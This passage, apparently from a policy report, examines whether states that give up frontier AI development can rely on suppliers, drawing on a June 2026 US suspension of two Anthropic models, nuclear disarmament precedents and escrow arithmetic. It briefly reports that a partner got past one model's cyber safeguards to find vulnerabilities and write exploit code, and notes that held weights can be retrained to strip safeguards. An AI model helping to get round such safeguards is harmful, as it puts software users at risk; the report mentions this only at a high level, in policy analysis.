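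| Published scientific results | No way to stop it | The knowledge, which everyone else has too |
| Trained people | No recall, though it can offer them jobs | Their skills, for as long as they stay |

Lockable chips are mostly a proposal. Such a chip would need regular authorisation to keep working, or would run only approved tasks, so how easily it could be switched off would depend more on the terms of the lock than on where the chip was. A chip that needed a new permit each month could be cut off almost as easily as remote access. A neutral body could hold the keys, and it could hold the model weights too.

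A revocable benefit can leave a country worse off than if it had never received it. A hospital that reorganises its work around a foreign model will have trouble if the model becomes unavailable, and it may have let go of the staff who did the work before. As a country uses remote access more, it stands to lose more when the access ends, and the supplier can demand more for restoring it.

Renouncing states should therefore prefer the benefits in the lower rows of the table, but these include some that suppliers have the most reason to withhold. A supplier's ability to cut off access is also a safety control. If users find a way to misuse a model that runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can add a filter or suspend their accounts. It can do neither when the weights are on someone else's computers, and whoever holds them can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Trained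 frontier researchers pose a similar risk to a supplier that wants no rivals, because they could staff a restarted programme.

Some benefits are hard to take back and also fairly safe to share. A published method for making a vaccine can't be withdrawn, and is usually far safer to share than the weights of a frontier model. Cash is fairly safe in modest amounts. Doctors and engineers who have learned to use AI in their work can keep those skills without being able to build a frontier system. These may be the best benefits for a cautious state to ask for, although a state that gave up a major programme would probably consider them poor compensation.

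### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use such models to defend important software.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a government licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in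 News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this case as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lawyers have not settled whether a model's answer to a foreigner's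 question counts as an export, a problem that Harvard Law Review raised soon after the order.

Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government's explanation was that a trusted partner (Amazon) had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level capabilities.

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

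The dispute was also about trust. An unnamed senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A single department was able to withdraw a product worldwide in an afternoon. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

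Foreign users of Fable 5 lost a general-purpose model and could fall back on an older one. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious for the few foreign organisations that had it, because they were using it to find security flaws before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies' cyber capabilities were "stunted". The harm that followed in so short a time is hard to estimate. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to an approved list of American organisations. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, but Anthropic was still working with the government at that point to extend access to its international partners. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

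In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, records these commitments.

Baran (2026), writing for a cybersecurity news site, reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the Commerce Department explicitly reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In the text he posted publicly, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick says only that the controls are withdrawn. The reservation may matter little, because the law that allowed one such letter would presumably allow another.

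The June suspension is poor evidence that the United States would abandon an agreement on AI benefits. Washington broke no promise to its allies, since no treaty guaranteed them these models. It also did not use the suspension to extract anything from them, and American customers lost access too. The suspension is much better evidence that remote access can be switched off. A government that was not a party to the customers' contracts ended their access within hours, even though the company wanted to keep serving them.

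An 18-day interruption also does not show what would happen in a longer one. The models came back quickly, perhaps partly because the order had cut off Americans as well. If Anthropic and its competitors learn to check nationality, a future order could exclude only foreigners, and far fewer people in the United States would have reason to complain. A state that had given up frontier AI would not know on the first day whether it faced a brief safety measure or the end of its benefits. It would be unlikely to restart an AI programme over a two-week outage, and a supplier could call each of many outages temporary.

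### Whether a rich supplier would keep its word anyway

An optimist can accept all of this and still expect the supplier to deliver. If advanced AI makes the supplier enormously rich, securing another country's prosperity might cost it only a tiny part of its income. It would also gain from trade with prosperous countries and want others to trust its promises.

In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources s times as productive in the weaker side's hands, that side needs only 1/s of them to be as well off as before. With a hundredfold gain in productivity, one percent is enough. But the stronger side can also do more with that one percent. If its goals have no natural limit, it may care more about what it could do with that share than about how small it is. Mohseni finds that the more capable such a party becomes, the more weight it must put on the weaker side's welfare before it will give up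 the share, until its own separate goals must count for almost nothing.

A government is unlikely to have goals of that sort all the time. Voters who are already comfortable might not miss one percent of national income, but a supplier competing with another leading power would be less willing to share, because every chip it gave away might put it at a disadvantage. Foreign aid gives some idea of how rich countries behave when generosity would cost them little. Since 1970 the United Nations has asked them to give 0.7 percent of national income. Most have never reached that level, and the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025.

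Trade is a stronger reason to expect continued access, because the supplier profits from each sale. But it protects access only to what the supplier wants to sell, at the price it wants to charge. Trade gives the supplier no reason to keep sharing its profits or to offer model access below the market price.

The argument from reputation depends on whether other states would hold one broken promise against the supplier in later dealings. Political scientists disagree about how far reputations carry over. George Downs and Michael Jones, in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), argue that a state has several reputations, so breaking one kind of agreement need not make it look unreliable in others. Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), studied three centuries of government borrowing and found that lenders did consider a borrower's past behavior.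 This is good evidence that reputation can work, but a borrowing government often has to return to the same sort of lender, while a supplier may never need another state to renounce frontier AI.

Research on military crises is less directly relevant because it is about threats. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its current power and interests rather than its past conduct. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that countries that had backed down in one dispute were more likely to face challenges later. Reputation probably carries over best when the new case resembles the old one and involves the same states. If so, a supplier that cheated one renouncing state would worry mainly about its reputation with the others. It might provide the promised benefits to all of them while it needed their cooperation,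 and stop once it did not.

The response to the June suspension was mixed. Brookings cites it as a reason for middle powers to build more capacity of their own, and says doubts about American trustworthiness are growing rapidly. Yet the EU joined Pax Silica late that month. Countries that lose trust in a supplier may go on cooperating with it for years while they look for alternatives, and a state that has given up its frontier AI programme has fewer of them.

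If the supplier gained a decisive strategic advantage, the arguments from trade and reputation would both weaken, because it would no longer need willing customers or partners. The argument that it could be generous at little cost might still hold. Mohseni cites Barnett's counterargument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Similarly, a supplier with nothing to fear from other states might see no point in keeping them poor. But it would then provide benefits only by choice, and the renouncing state could do nothing if a later government chose to stop. The supplier could also seize money or chips it had already handed over, though it would find published knowledge much harder to take back.

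## States that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes

Several governments have given up nuclear weapons, or the means of making them, usually in return for fuel, money, trade or promises about their security. These cases are the nearest precedents for giving up frontier AI, because the concession was strategic and often hard to reverse. Most of them came under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promises not to have nuclear weapons.

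### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. There were also some 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads, which Moscow took back in the first half of 1992. Steven Pifer writes in *The Trilateral Process* (2011) that before giving up the strategic warheads, Kyiv wanted protection for its sovereignty, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and a say in how the destruction would happen. Uranium from a warhead can be diluted into fuel for power stations, so the warheads had commercial as well as military value.

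In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that, within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia and Russia would send Ukraine fuel rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian and Russian officials then drew up monthly schedules for both. Russia's atomic ministry could not afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million against an existing uranium contract. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling.

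This part of the bargain worked. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, the fuel began to arrive by April, and apart from brief delays both kept moving until the last trains left on 31 May 1996. Ukraine had given up its tactical warheads in 1992 without compensation, but while it still held the strategic ones, it got Russia to write off $400–520 million of its energy debt in return for the tactical ones. A dispute over that write-off in May 1996 threatened to delay the final shipments, but the two governments settled it in time. Ukraine might have found it harder to collect the money a month later, when it had no warheads left to withhold.

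Ukraine asked for a treaty with security guarantees, and American officials refused. In diplomatic English, a guarantee suggests a duty to defend, as in NATO, and an assurance does not. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, so the Americans stated in the negotiating record that the word meant only "assurance".

The United States, Russia and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), better known as the Budapest Memorandum, has six short articles. The three powers "reaffirm" that they will respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force and economic coercion. They also undertake to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto, but only against aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". If a question arises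 about these commitments, the parties "will consult", but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and names no body to rule on whether one has occurred.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014, after protests had driven out a Ukrainian president friendly to Moscow, and invaded the whole country in 2022. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls this a gross violation of the memorandum. Vladimir Putin argued in March 2014 that a revolution had produced a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had signed no binding commitments. Ukraine called for the consultations it had been keen to include in the text, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, almost twenty years after signing it.

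In 2011, Pifer judged the whole process a success and thought its lessons might help in talks with North Korea and Iran. That was a reasonable view given the evidence of the first seventeen years. But a long record of compliance is weak evidence that a promise will be kept if nobody has yet had a strong reason to break it.

How much Ukraine gave up is disputed. Its soldiers guarded the warheads and manned the launch posts, but American officials had been told that a launch needed orders from both the Russian and Ukrainian presidents, and Russia had removed the firing devices from warheads in storage. The legal scholar George Bogden, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), says that Western analysts thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and gained full control within 12 to 18 months. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, whose account appears in NTI's *Risky Business*, stresses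 that Kyiv had neither operational control nor the fuel cycle to sustain an independent arsenal. Both could be right, since Ukraine might have been able to use the ageing warheads for some years but not to replace them. Declassified records from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, support the more sceptical view that Ukraine lacked the resources to maintain them.

Ukraine was therefore giving up something like an unfinished programme that would take a year or more to restart. This had bargaining value because the United States and Russia both badly wanted it gone. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* notes that Yuri Kostenko, a Ukrainian minister at the time, thinks his country could have got more for it. However, according to Bogden, the United States threatened Ukraine with isolation if it held out, and Russia threatened to cut off its oil and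 gas.

### Libya

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Much of the equipment was still in crates. American planes and a ship carried it away in early 2004, so Libya lost most of its nuclear leverage within months.

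The main rewards came fairly quickly. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Western oil companies returned. Muammar Gaddafi's government still thought it had received too little. In November 2009 it held back its last highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms in spent reactor fuel bound for Russia. According to leaked American cables, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained to the US ambassador that the new relationship was developing too slowly. Libya released the shipment a month later.

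An uprising began in February 2011, and the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians as Gaddafi's troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him.

The 2011 intervention in Libya probably did not break the 2003 bargain. Neither Washington nor London had promised to keep Gaddafi in power or to stay out of a revolt, and neither attacked to escape its commitments. That distinction would have made little difference to Gaddafi. A state that gives up a strategic technology can receive everything it was promised and still become easier to attack years later over an unrelated dispute. It is unknown whether Gaddafi's nuclear programme would have protected him. He was far from having a bomb in 2003, but eight more years of work might have made Western governments hesitate.

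### North Korea

North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon under the Agreed Framework, which it signed with the United States in October 1994. It shut down a small reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, stopped building two larger reactors, and let international inspectors watch the site. In return, it was to receive two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The two countries were also to move gradually towards normal relations.

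North Korea did not have to dismantle anything at the start. It would give inspectors a full account of its nuclear past only when much of the first new reactor was built, just before the key nuclear parts arrived. It would finish dismantling its old plants when the second reactor was complete. This sequence would leave both sides with some leverage until the end.

The oil promised to North Korea came, though often late. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Part of the reason was that Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked both the deal and the annual request for money to pay for it. President Clinton eased some trade sanctions only in 2000.

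Meanwhile, North Korea was cheating by buying enrichment technology from Khan's network in the late 1990s, which offered a second route to a bomb. American diplomats confronted North Korea in October 2002, and the consortium in charge of the project stopped the oil shipments. By the end of February 2003 North Korea had expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT and restarted its reactor. The consortium suspended construction later that year with the new reactors about a third finished, and abandoned them in 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

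The United States and North Korea blame each other for the collapse of the 1994 Agreed Framework, and both have a case. The freeze held for eight years, during which Yongbyon produced no new plutonium and the two larger reactors decayed beyond use. One weakness was that part of the reward could not be delivered in usable stages. Fuel oil came in shipments, so either side could respond if one was late. But the promised light-water reactors would generate no electricity until one was finished, and North Korea had to wait nearly a decade to find out whether that would happen.

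### Iran

Iran's 2015 agreement with the five NPT nuclear powers, Germany and the European Union is the clearest case of a supplier breaking its word while the other side complied. Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In January 2016 the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. Iran's oil exports recovered and it regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad, though big Western banks remained wary of dealing with it.

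Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the agreement, withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its regional allies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In Patell and Guest's terms, the type of the supplier, here the United States, had changed.

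The European parties wanted to keep supplying the benefits but could not. The company they set up to handle trade with Iran completed only one transaction, because businesses feared losing access to the American market. The United States could in effect cancel other countries' promises as well as its own, much as it could stop Anthropic from serving willing customers in June 2026.

Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, then did so in steps. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. It had kept several thousand centrifuges running under the agreement, which gave it leverage, but using that leverage did not bring the benefits back. Talks with the Biden administration failed in 2022. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause that allowed any party to restore UN sanctions if Iran seriously failed to comply, without a veto by the permanent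 members of the Security Council. The sanctions returned in late September, although Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. Iran had no comparable way to penalise the United States in 2018 and could only stop complying itself.

By then Iran had also been through a war. Israel attacked in June 2025 and American bombers struck three nuclear sites. Iran then barred inspectors from the damaged facilities. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire paused the fighting in April, and a memorandum followed in June. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says the memorandum ended the war. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that it soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route Iran had closed.

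On 1 December 2026 there was still no settlement, and Iran still had nuclear material. American warships were blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers through the strait, and Qatar was trying to revive the talks. Trump had said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. In a report the next day, the IAEA asked for access to tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran is storing uranium enriched to 60 percent.

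The worked example assumed that nobody would obstruct a restart, and Iran's experience suggests that this was too optimistic. A government that restarts a programme because its benefits have stopped will look to its adversaries much like one racing for the weapon, and they may bomb it. That risk weakens the threat to restart. Israel had opposed the agreement from the beginning and had threatened to attack for years before it, so the American withdrawal was not the only cause of the wars.

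### South Africa and Kazakhstan

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had them dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993. Nobody paid him to give them up. Cuban troops, whose presence in Angola had worried his predecessors, were leaving, and he wanted to end his country's isolation. Some historians think his government also did not want a successor led by the African National Congress to inherit the weapons. South Africa's isolation ended mainly because apartheid ended. The country kept about 220 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and has resisted American requests to part with it.

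The case therefore offers little evidence about whether suppliers keep their promises. It does show that a state can disarm without suffering for it when the threats it armed against have faded.

Kazakhstan is a better comparison with Ukraine. It had 104 of the largest Soviet missiles, each able to carry up to ten warheads, and about 40 heavy bombers. For a time it argued that it deserved temporary nuclear status under the NPT because the Soviet Union had tested bombs on its territory since 1949. Pifer writes that by May 1992 President Nazarbayev had returned to his original preference for giving up the weapons. Kazakhstan joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state in February 1994. The United States helped pay for dismantling the missile sites and bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Kazakhstan had inherited. The last warheads left for Russia in 1995.

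Kazakhstan also received a memorandum in Budapest from the same three powers, with much the same wording as Ukraine's, but Russia has not attacked Kazakhstan. Something other than the text must explain the different outcomes. Kazakhstan stayed in Russia's military alliance while Ukraine sought closer ties with the West, so Russia had more reason to break its promise to Ukraine.

### Peaceful nuclear technology under the NPT

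Article IV of the NPT is the closest thing to a worldwide bargain of this kind. All parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. American and Soviet negotiators first proposed only a ban on the spread of weapons. Countries that would be giving up the option of building them, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade, demanded something in return.

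Scholars disagree about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty was really a trade of nuclear assistance for renouncing weapons. The historian Dane Swango argues that in 1968 the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced weapons, and that it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that the prospect of assistance did persuade some states to join, because most major suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments after India's nuclear test in 1974. Stafford and Trager discuss both arguments and side with Gibbons in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary working paper.

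Delivery has been uneven. Many members have bought reactors, and the IAEA gives them technical help and safety advice. But Article IV sets no quantities or dates, and the main exporters have restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which can also serve a weapons programme. In 2008 these exporters agreed to sell civilian technology to India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Members that had renounced weapons to get such technology could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

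Stafford and Trager argue that sharing technology can be easier to sustain than paying cash. They model two rivals doing AI research over many periods. Each discovery is useful but may harm both sides, and has a small chance of being the transformative AI that wins the race. If the laggard agrees to stop, and the leader hands over an older discovery every time it makes a new one, the gap between them stays constant. The laggard can always resume the race from the same distance behind, so the leader has a continuing reason to share.

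If the leader pays in cash, its lead grows while the laggard is idle, so it has less reason to keep paying. If the laggard can foresee when the payments will stop, it would do better to resume racing shortly before then. The leader can foresee this too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so the deal fails from the start. In Stafford and Trager's computations, technology sharing succeeds where cash fails if ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off. Under other assumptions cash works, sometimes where sharing does not.

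Sharing also depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one of the paper's numerical examples, sharing works only when the laggard is exactly two steps behind. If it is one step behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather let it race. Most countries are probably too far behind in AI for this mechanism to help them. A supplier that wants fewer states near the frontier for safety reasons would also be reluctant to keep a former rival only two steps behind.

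Nuclear history partly supports that reluctance. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although one also found that states that had joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Half a dozen cases are too few to establish how often suppliers break their promises, particularly when those cases are famous for having gone wrong. Argentina and Brazil wound down rival nuclear programmes around 1990. Sweden dropped its plans for a bomb, and Taiwan and South Korea gave up secret programmes under American pressure. None of these cases is known for broken promises, and few people outside the field have heard of them. A list of every renunciation would make outcomes look considerably better for the states that renounced, but it would also include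 many cases like South Africa's, in which nobody had promised much.

A bad outcome also does not show that renunciation caused it. If Ukraine had kept its old warheads and struggled to maintain them, Russia might still have attacked, perhaps earlier, and Western governments might have cut off support. North Korea broke its own undertakings, so its unfinished reactors are poor evidence of what happens to a state that honours its commitments. Iran in 2018 is the only case here to which this objection does not apply.

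Distinguishing promises of goods from promises of restraint seems more useful than counting how often promises were broken overall. Ukraine received fuel and debt relief because each side could see what the other had delivered that month and could stop its own deliveries. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date, was not delivered in monthly instalments, and had to hold long after Ukraine gave up its last warhead. Sanctions relief has some of the same weakness because the government granting it can reverse it at any time, as one government did.

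Medicines, chips and money resemble the fuel rods Ukraine received, and suppliers could deliver them in step with the closing of data centres. Forethought's commitment that nobody will use AI to violate a country's sovereignty resembles the Budapest Memorandum. Future model access and a share of future profits are harder to classify because they are goods, but the supplier would deliver most of them after the renouncing state had nothing left to hand over.

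### What officials say they learned

A government deciding whether to give up frontier AI will remember the famous cases rather than consult a balanced sample. Officials in the countries involved have spoken bluntly about those cases.

North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, that the West had coaxed Gaddafi into disarming with promises of security and then attacked him. In 2016 its state news agency claimed that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had both fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes. These statements are also convenient for a government that had tested its first bomb five years before Gaddafi fell. North Korean officials have acknowledged the limits of the comparison when it suited them. When an American official proposed Libya as a model for disarmament in 2018, Kim Kye Gwan, a senior diplomat, replied that it was absurd to compare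 his nuclear-armed country with one that had barely started developing nuclear weapons.

Iran's supreme leader at the time, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar lesson in March 2011, mocking Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. His government still signed an agreement four years later, so a bad precedent need not prevent a deal. After the American withdrawal and two wars, Iran's terms are much harder. The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish with no breakthrough* (2026) describes a seven-step plan in which the United States would end its blockade, permit oil sales and cancel new sanctions. Iran would reopen the strait, but would discuss its nuclear programme only after verifying that its conditions had been met. Trump rejected the plan in September 2026. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports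 that the security chief has repeated that Iran will not send its enriched uranium to another country under any deal with Washington. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad before sanctions were lifted.

Five days before the 2022 invasion, Volodymyr Zelensky said in Munich that if consultations under the Budapest Memorandum failed again, Ukraine would be entitled to doubt everything it had agreed to in 1994. On the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, Ukraine's foreign ministry called it a monument to short-sightedness. Public support for nuclear status has also grown, though it is hard to say by how much because figures for earlier support differ. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that support reached 49.3 percent in late 2014, up from a previous high of 33 percent in 1994, but Euromaidan Press cites a 1993 poll that put it at 45.3 percent.

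Even when such lessons don't fairly reflect the evidence, they can lead states to demand more before they agree to give up frontier AI. An AI supplier would be unlikely to reassure anyone by pointing out, correctly, that nobody had guaranteed Gaddafi's survival.

| Case | What it gave up | Promised in return | What arrived | When leverage ended | Who broke the deal, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
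| Ukraine (goods) | About 1,900 strategic warheads, plus tactical ones | Reactor fuel, debt relief, dismantling aid | All three, with brief delays | 1996 | Nobody |
| Ukraine (security) | The same warheads | Respect for borders, no use of force | Held until 2014 | 1996 | Russia, as Ukraine turned to the West |
| Libya | Early nuclear programme, chemical weapons, missiles | Sanctions relief, normal relations | Mostly delivered by 2006 | Mostly 2004; last uranium 2009 | Disputed; NATO intervened in an uprising |
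| North Korea | Plutonium programme, frozen but not dismantled | Two reactors, fuel oil, better relations | Most of the oil, no reactors | Never | Both; secret enrichment on one side, delays on the other |
| Iran | Most enriched uranium, two-thirds of centrifuges | Sanctions relief | Just over two years of it | Never fully | United States, after a change of president; Iran exceeded limits a year later |
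| South Africa | Six bombs | Nothing specific | End of isolation, mainly through the end of apartheid | Never fully; it kept the uranium | Nobody |
| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles and their warheads, 40 bombers | Dismantling aid, security assurances | Both, so far | 1995 | Nobody |
| NPT members (Article IV) | The right to build nuclear weapons | Exchange of civilian technology | Reactors and advice, unevenly | Varies by country | No clear breach; the wording is vague |

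## Escrow held by a third party

While Ukraine still had warheads, it could withhold the next trainload if Russia's reactor fuel did not arrive. A state that has closed its AI programme has much less to withhold. Before closing it, the state could ask the supplier to place something valuable in escrow, which means that a third party would hold it and release, return or forfeit it on conditions agreed in advance. House purchases use escrow when an agent holds the buyer's money until the seller hands over the title.

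### Prepaid stocks and bonds

The supplier can deposit a stock of the benefits themselves, such as money, chips or medicines, at the start. The holder then passes them on to the renouncing state over the years or keeps them in case the normal supply stops. The supplier has no later decision to make about those goods, so the state can still receive them if the supplier no longer wants to provide them.

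A bond remains the supplier's property. The supplier gets it back, or keeps using it, as long as it delivers the benefits from its other resources. The supplier still decides every year whether to deliver, but it loses the bond if it stops.

A prepaid stock protects better than a bond against a change of government. New leaders who are determined to end supply whatever the consequences will forfeit the bond, but the holder will keep delivering the goods it already has to the renouncing state. A bond can back promises that cannot be prepaid because the goods do not exist yet, such as an undiscovered medicine or a model to be trained in 2040. The supplier can deposit chips today that it will lose if it later withholds the medicine or the model.

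The supplier also has reason to distrust prepayment, because the state could collect the whole stock and then restart its AI programme. The holder therefore has to release the stock in instalments, and return the remainder to the supplier if inspectors find that the state has restarted the programme.

Even a reserve that covers only part of the promise can help. In the worked example, the state would get 30 a year from rivalry, and the supplier promised it 40. If the state needs eight years to rebuild and gets nothing meanwhile, rebuilding is worth only about 12.9 a year to it, so it would accept a cut from 40 to 13. A reserve worth about 171 would pay it 30 a year throughout the rebuilding. The state would then be no worse off than if it had never signed, and it could refuse any payment below 30.

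### How large a bond must be

A supplier that breaks its promise saves the yearly payment b, but loses 60 a year once the state has rebuilt its programme T years later. With a discount factor of d per year, the bond must be worth at least the difference between the two:

(b − 60 × d^T) / (1 − d).

For a payment of 40, a discount factor of 0.9 and a restart time of eight years, that is about 142, or three and a half years of benefits.

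| Restart time | Smallest bond that works | In years of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | None needed | 0 |
| 5 years | 46 | 1.1 |
| 8 years | 142 | 3.5 |
| 10 years | 191 | 4.8 |
| 15 years | 276 | 6.9 |
| Restart impossible | 400 | 10 |

If the state can never restart frontier AI development, the bond alone must secure the supplier's promises, so it must equal the present value of all the promised benefits.

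A bond that is large enough at signing may later become too small. If AI doubled all the payoffs, the supplier would save twice as much by not paying, and the bond for an eight-year restart time would have to rise from 142 to 283. If the payment stayed the same but the supplier pulled so far ahead that renewed rivalry left it with 90 a year instead of 60, the bond would have to rise to 271.

The formula also assumes that the supplier is certain to lose the bond immediately after a breach. If it had an even chance of keeping the bond, the bond would again have to be 283. If the case took eight years to decide and the supplier kept the use of its asset in the meantime, the bond would have to be 329.

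These figures measure what the supplier would lose by forfeiting its deposit, which can differ greatly from the deposit's size. A supplier that will never get its deposit back, and earns nothing from it, has nothing more to lose by forfeiting it. A deposit that stays in escrow indefinitely must therefore be worth something to the supplier every year, in this case at least 14.2. Cash earning 4 percent would meet that requirement only if the deposit were about 350. Tying up that much at such a low return would cost the supplier more than the 200 it gains from the deal relative to rivalry. The supplier would lose far less by pledging an asset that it can keep using at nearly full value.

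### When to return the bond, and who could seize it

Patell and Guest suggest using chips as the escrow deposit. In their proposal, the United States would forfeit the deposit for threatening another country's survival with AI rather than for withholding benefits, so their analysis needs some adapting. They describe three difficulties with escrow.

It is unclear when the supplier should get its bond back. If the agreement names a date, a supplier acting in bad faith can wait until then and break its promise the next day. In the worked example, if the supplier stopped paying as soon as it had its bond back, a state that needed eight years to restart would need about nine and a half years of payments to be no worse off than if it had refused the deal. A state that could never restart would need a little over thirteen years of payments.

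Patell and Guest propose leaving the asset in escrow indefinitely and letting the United States use it. A large number of AI chips would sit in a jurisdiction that the United States has little control over, and Americans would run them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host might be able to seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the escrow could end a fixed number of years after AI reached some agreed level, which would give other countries time to negotiate or catch up. A renouncing state could use those years to collect benefits that are hard to take back.

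The deposit must also be large enough to deter a breach, which is harder to achieve for promises of restraint than for promises of benefits. Domination might be worth almost anything to an aggressive government, so no politically acceptable deposit may be large enough to stop it. By contrast, a supplier that skips a benefit payment gains only that payment. Both kinds of deposit still have to keep up with the supplier's growth. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or pledging things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. However, it would be hard to estimate what a government would give up to keep an artefact.

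A supplier with overwhelming power could take its assets back by force. The holder might deter this by threatening to destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the protected country, since the attacker would then have to strike both places at once. This defence is weaker if the supplier withholds benefits instead of invading. An invasion is obvious, but the holder might need months to establish that benefits had been withheld, and the supplier could use that time to recover its chips. However, sending troops into a third country to save a few years' worth of benefits is a much bigger step than failing to provide them. A bond is therefore likely to restrain a supplier that has become reluctant to provide benefits, but unlikely to restrain one that is willing to use force.

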